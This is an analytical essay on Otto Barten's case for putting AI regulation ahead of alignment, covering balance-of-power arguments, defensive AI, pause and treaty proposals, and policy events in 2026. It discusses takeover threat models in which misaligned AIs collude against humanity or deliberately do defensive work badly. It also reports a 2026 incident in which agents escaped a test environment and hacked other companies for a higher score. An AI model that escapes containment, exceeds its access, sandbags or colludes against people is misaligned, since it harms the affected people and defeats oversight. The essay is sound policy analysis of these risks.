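Barten had himself relied on a balance of power between AIs in a LessWrong post listed under February 2024. He was responding to *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes people gradually losing control as AIs take over more of society's work. Barten put the chance of this ending in existential catastrophe below 0.1%. He argued that each AI would run only a small part of the world and would be far from able to take over alone. Companies and governments would introduce AIs over many years, leaving time to correct mistakes. The AIs would also have different goals, so if one tried to seize power, many others would join humans in resisting it.

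This seems to conflict with Barten's view that a world of many powerful AIs needs strict regulation to survive. He explains that the AIs in the February post are below takeover level. If many AIs could each take over, he expects the first conflict over resources would set off a successful takeover.

That makes the two positions consistent, but it relies on a fairly fixed line between AIs that can take over and AIs that can't. In the 2025 study, Barten and Martin accept that defensive AI could move this line. An AI that could overpower today's world might be unable to overpower a world with many strong, friendly AIs. So it isn't obvious why a balance of power should work below takeover level but fail above it. Barten would need to show that attackers will improve faster than defenses, and the study leaves this open.

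Commenters mostly criticized the February post for understating the danger. One put the chance of extinction in Christiano's scenario at about 90%, noting that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without any master plan. Another expected AIs to cooperate at least as well as people do, since training rewards cooperation and trade benefits both sides. Barten had also written that if an AI-run company used up too much oxygen, there would be a public outcry and plenty of time to regulate. A commenter replied that this holds only while humans still control the media and the government, and that AIs would later settle such matters among themselves.

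Barten now understood the scenario to involve superhuman AIs in many powerful positions, and he conceded that they could cause human extinction if they all worked together. He still thought this unlikely, because people would employ a journalist AI to criticize a CEO AI, for example, and a policymaker AI to restrain both. But he was less confident about setting an upper limit on the risk. He had already treated a coordinated takeover by many AIs as a separate and larger danger, which he compared to Rome handing its defense to frontier tribes of doubtful loyalty. The same concern applies to any plan that relies on AIs for defense.

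### One aligned laboratory among several

Whether AIs would side with each other came up again in July 2025, in the debate over *AI 2027*. In that scenario, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published in April, misaligned superintelligences wipe out humanity unless the leading laboratory slows down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenged this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thought the scenario gave the leading AI godlike powers while hardly improving everyone else's defenses. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings. He preferred protecting potential victims, or "armor the sheep", to trying to eliminate every attacker.

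In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a LessWrong post commenting on Buterin's text, Kokotajlo replied that people don't always have this choice. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armor. He agreed that a rival aligned superintelligence could prepare defenses against any particular attack, but feared that one six months behind would lose anyway. He also expected laboratories that worked to align their AIs to fall more than three months behind those that didn't.

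Tom Davidson disagreed, arguing that building factories and weapons takes years, so a six-month delay might not matter much. He thought Buterin's view should make people happier about a world where only one laboratory solves alignment. This directly challenges Barten's claim that aligning a single AI leaves the danger largely in place. Davidson's optimism depends on the physical build-up being slow and the aligned laboratory not being too far behind.

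Protection from unaligned AIs also depends on there being an aligned one. Abram Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AIs are all allied against humanity and would be developing the defensive technology themselves, so they could do the work badly on purpose. Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with humans and inform on the others. Finnveden favored offering such deals but doubted that humans would credibly promise enough to make them reliable.

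Having many AIs therefore doesn't protect people if the same training methods have given them all similar faults. Alignment research is then worth more than Barten's essay suggests, because without it there are no trustworthy AIs to defend people. Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense in the relevant sense, and he wants states to govern AGI development together.

### Will anyone put the defenses in place?

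Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's post, raised a more practical objection to the expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down risky research on viruses, let alone invested heavily in defenses.

Barten has the same worry in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, his commentary on a paper from the think tank RAND. The paper's hypothesis is that practical safeguards can protect important infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Barten finds this very attractive because a sufficiently hardened world would be safe from anyone's AI, including openly available models. Safeguards around the AI itself don't help when a careless or malicious person can remove them.

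Barten doubts that RAND's proposals would protect people from unaligned AIs. Several of the safeguards are already in use, and human attackers have defeated some of them. RAND's paper also calls for repeated security reviews, which might take years, too long if an AI is improving fast. He is more hopeful about a proposal to require several people to act together to open a critical system. If an AI had a 30% chance of persuading each of three guards independently, it would persuade all three less than 3% of the time. But the same argument might work on all of them, which would make the chance much higher.

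Barten says his estimate of the risk would fall significantly if serious researchers and policymakers acknowledged and acted on the possibility that superintelligence might take over. He would like them to reduce the number of people with access to the most dangerous weapons and to vital infrastructure, lengthen the chain of people an AI would have to convince, and track dangerous abilities in AI models. He didn't see this happening when he wrote the post.

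The history of computer security partly supports Barten. Barak, though more hopeful about defense, concedes that people are slow to adopt good practice. His example is MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Its weaknesses were known in 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020, though stronger methods had long been available. A plan that relies on defensive AI would also need people to install the defenses before an attack.

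## Does it follow that regulation should come before alignment?

Barten thinks that people can't count on defense, and that the leading laboratories aren't planning a pivotal act. That leaves regulation, and in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* he draws four consequences:

1. People would need regulation even after solving alignment, because careless or hostile actors could still run a superintelligence without safeguards.
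2. Governments that can keep almost everyone away from advanced AI can keep the leading laboratories away too, so the same powers could enforce a pause.
3. If governments could keep a pause going, they would remove the existential risk without anyone ever solving alignment.
4. Aligning a superintelligence would hardly change the rules, which would still have to cover everyone except a handful of trusted laboratories.

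If defense isn't enough, excluding outsiders follows fairly directly, but going from there to a pause is a shakier step. Inspectors would do much the same work in both cases, but the politics differ because excluding outsiders protects the leading laboratories' business, whereas a pause would shut much of it down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for strict laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

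The claim about a lasting pause is true almost by definition, so the difficulty is making a pause last. As for the fourth consequence, alignment may not change the rules for outsiders, but regulators must still decide which laboratories to trust, and to do that they need a way to recognize an aligned AI.

### From "necessary" to "most urgent"

Regulation could be indispensable and still not be the best use of a researcher's next hour. Similarly, a city needs both hospitals and sewers, but where it should spend its next million depends on how much good the money would do in each place, and so partly on what it already spends there.

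Barten puts regulation first because he thinks it is more likely to succeed. It requires good enough coordination between governments, while the alternative requires someone to align a superintelligence before an unaligned one can take over, and then use it for a successful pivotal act. But extra effort doesn't always help the likelier plan most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulation has a 30% chance of success and a thousand extra people would raise it to 31%, while the alternative has a 5% chance and the same people would raise it to 8%. Regulation would still be more likely to succeed, but the thousand people would do more good working on alignment. Other numbers could reverse that conclusion, and Barten doesn't estimate how much extra people would help either plan.

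He also doesn't say how many people work on each problem. In 2020 he argued for campaigning partly because hardly anyone was doing it, and that reason gets weaker as others join in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that MIRI started with alignment research and began shifting toward policy and communications in mid-2023. Barten's comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment, because it counts only alignment followed by a pivotal act. Alignment research might also help with defense, and it makes the leading laboratories' own AIs safer for as long as the law lets them continue.

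Barten sees the main benefit of alignment as economic, so he would leave it to industry. Companies do have a commercial reason to build AIs that do what customers want, but they may not have enough reason to look for faults that would appear only in a much more powerful system. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws accuse the laboratories of rushing to build highly capable systems before solving alignment. Barten would make companies prove that their AIs are safe, but somebody independent has to be able to check the proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that developers may have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. So at least some alignment researchers probably need to work outside industry.

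### Could permanent enforcement lock in tyranny?

One LessWrong commenter worried that guaranteeing nobody ever builds AGI without permission would require a society more stable than any state has ever been. People might then be unable to remove a bad government, and could end up under a permanent tyranny even without AI.

Barten was much less pessimistic. He expected people to keep their democracies and freedom of expression, while some companies and researchers would lose the freedom to do certain things, as happens under many laws. He added that even if someone built an aligned AGI, governments would need almost the same rules to stop others from running AGI unsafely.

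The commenter replied that democracies have checks and balances because they can't rely on officials to be unselfish. Officials who could detect forbidden AI projects for centuries could use the same surveillance against dissidents. The commenter asked what institution could detect these projects without being able to target dissidents, and Barten didn't describe one.

Much depends on how many people the authorities would have to watch. If takeover-level AI requires an enormous data center, they can inspect those and leave everyone else alone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that this kind of control can get harder because, although the best AI costs more and more to train, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Something that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming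 laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a nuclear weapon that required less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner is writing about people who misuse AI, for example to make smallpox or attack a power grid. She would prepare for these abilities before they spread, rather than try to contain them forever. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help infrastructure companies improve their security. She calls the time before the abilities spread an "adaptation buffer" and supports limited restrictions to lengthen it.

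Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To hold back dangerous abilities, governments would have to restrict these models and license new ones, and might end up permanently controlling what people can build and publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the effort.

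Toner says her argument doesn't cover takeover, and she is much less confident that people could adapt to machines smarter than themselves, so she isn't arguing against Barten. But her point about cost is still a problem for him. The first takeover-level AI will probably require one of the largest computing clusters in the world, and regulators can watch those. Barten wants nobody ever to build such AI unsafely, so the rule must still work once it is cheap to build.

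A full pause might slow the fall in cost, which comes largely from people improving algorithms and chips. If regulators excluded only unlicensed developers, the best-funded laboratories would keep making improvements that eventually leaked. This is a reason to prefer a pause to letting only licensed laboratories continue. But a pause that also covered research and chip design would require more surveillance, which was the commenter's original worry.

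### Is the choice a false one?

One commenter called regulation versus a pivotal act a false dichotomy and recommended several essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky discusses how careful developers could use safe AIs to protect people from dangerous ones built elsewhere. The commenter said that people in AI policy were focusing on near-term rules because they were urgent, and that these people didn't expect rules alone to keep everyone safe indefinitely.

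Barten could accept much of this, because his essay allows for mixtures of regulation, defense and pivotal acts. But if regulation is mainly a way to gain time, its value depends on what people do with that time. If nobody worked on alignment or defense during a ten-year pause, the danger would be the same when the pause ended. So regulation could be the first thing to put in place even if not every researcher should work on it first. Barten avoids this conclusion only if the restrictions can last as long as the danger does.

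### What would persuade governments to act?

Alignment research might also be the best way to get regulation. The commenter who expected aligned AI to gain an unbeatable lead thought the biggest obstacle to a ban was doubt about how dangerous misalignment is. If the risk is high, researchers could remove that doubt by demonstrating it.

Barten disagreed. In his experience of public debate, people readily believe AI isn't on their side but have trouble believing it could take over any time soon. The commenter answered that AI would keep getting visibly more powerful, making people more afraid of disaster but also more eager to get AI first. In 2023 the eagerness seemed stronger than the fear, judging by hearings in Congress and the rejection of an open letter calling for a pause.

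The Observatory's surveys show growing awareness, but they can't show why the other respondents don't list AI. Barten reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share of US respondents who listed AI was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* gives 19% for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in the Observatory's earlier research. Barten suspects that the latest rise came from faster AI progress and a summer of incidents involving rogue AI.

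The best-known of those incidents fits both sides of the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, paused its model training and later said that AI development might have to slow down. The incident showed that the agents were both capable, which Barten would emphasize, and misaligned, which the commenter would emphasize.

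Awareness doesn't necessarily lead to the kind of law Barten wants. On the LessWrong copy of his survey post, a reader objected that asking people to rank the causes of extinction is a poor way to learn how likely they think extinction is. The reply was that asking for a probability had worked worse, because many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any existential risk from AI. American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66% in the Observatory's surveys, but in December 2025 Barten still thought a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was unlikely.

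Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilizing them. Messages about jobs and children worked best. Voters may therefore get AI laws for reasons that have little to do with takeover, and a law that protects children from chatbots needn't limit anyone's access to advanced AI.

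### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Barten made his proposal more concrete in TIME in November 2024. He acknowledged that many people found an immediate pause politically unacceptable and didn't want to give up the benefits of AI so early. Under his Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders only once AI came "too close to loss of control". At least the United States and China would have to sign. Barten argues that they would then have an interest in checking on each other and preventing dangerous projects elsewhere.

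The 2025 treaty paper by Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposes how regulation would work. Regulators would first look at how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Models above a threshold would need audits during development, and their developers would need audits of their security and management. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would set the threshold. Thresholds in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000.

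The institutes would also judge the results. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, whether from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use, states would have to pause its development. Ideally, this would include military projects. Some other proposals let a single international laboratory continue above a threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues make no such exception.

To detect cheating, states would trace chip sales through customs and financial records, look for data centers by satellite and by their energy use, and inspect sites. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation they use. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most practical method and devices built into the chips the least practical. They concede that verification may get harder if computing power becomes more widely available, which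 is the problem Toner raises.

The decision to pause depends on a judgment that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. Barten suggests allowing a general AI if its developer can show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% per year, a standard he takes from nuclear reactors. In the earlier example with 20 actors, this would mean about a 99% chance of no takeover in 30 years. But the treaty paper describes AI model testing as an immature science, and the British institute had said that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Regulators would need much better ways to predict what an AI will do, and developing them is partly alignment research. The treaty therefore gives alignment a larger role than Barten's essay did.

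Waiting too long is also a danger. One reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Barten warns that a breakthrough might lead to AGI after only a few months of training, and he wants the treaty in place before then. Scholefield and colleagues admit that the public and politicians may react only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents.

MIRI's plan goes further. Once governments have built its proposed off-switch, Barnett and Scher want them to use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI. If an AI were already causing an emergency, governments would deal with that first. They would then impose a pause of months or years, followed by a longer moratorium. Barten's treaty might never lead to a pause if every model passed its audits, whereas Barnett and Scher think a Halt will eventually be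 necessary.

They don't treat the Halt as a complete solution, though. It would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in under this plan as medium, the same as under today's light regulation, but expect a far lower risk of losing control. They think a treaty that binds all its members equally would be harder to abuse than a halt imposed by one country. Still, they say research is needed on how to protect against illegitimate power grabs.

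### Barten's bet in 2026

Barten bet on coordination in 2023, when governments and companies showed little interest in slowing down. That had changed considerably by late 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. It asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

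*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September. State lawmakers had just urged the laboratories to agree together on how to pace their work. Such an agreement could slow the companies that joined it, but it wouldn't bind anyone else.

Amodei's November plan would put some restrictions into law. He proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a general slowing of frontier AI development, and a "speed limit" on AIs that help build their successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and a government power to block training or releases. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, as Parekh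 (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cool response outside Anthropic, although leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were calling for limits at about the same time. Sacks's criticism has some force against rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, but less against a waiting period that delays those companies.

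President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, and the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this but also wants the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions limit access to advanced AI for only some actors. Kapoor and Narayanan consider them a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because people elsewhere can still use open models or rent access to the best ones.

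| Measure | Whom it would restrict | Would it limit access for every actor? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody yet | No, but it asks for tools that could help |
| Joint pacing by the laboratories | Companies that agree to it | No |
| Amodei's plan | Leading developers under US law | No |
| US-China hotline | Nobody | No |
| US chip export controls | Buyers in certain countries | No |
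| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Developers in countries that sign | Only if its members also stop projects elsewhere |
| MIRI's Halt | Developers and users of the most advanced AI worldwide | Yes, if governments can enforce it |

Amodei's plan fits Barten's broad definition of regulation because it could delay or block access to advanced AI, but it falls well short of the global, indefinite limits that Barten thinks people need. Only the treaty and the Halt come close to those limits, and governments have adopted neither.

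These events support Barten's expectation that growing concern would make regulation easier, but also the commenter's expectation of more eagerness to get AI first. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI before democracies do. Commenting on *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), PipFoweraker had doubted that the leading states would give up their advantage, given how hard it has been to get large economies to accept meaningful limits on carbon emissions. The hotline doesn't test that doubt, since neither country has to give up anything to use it.
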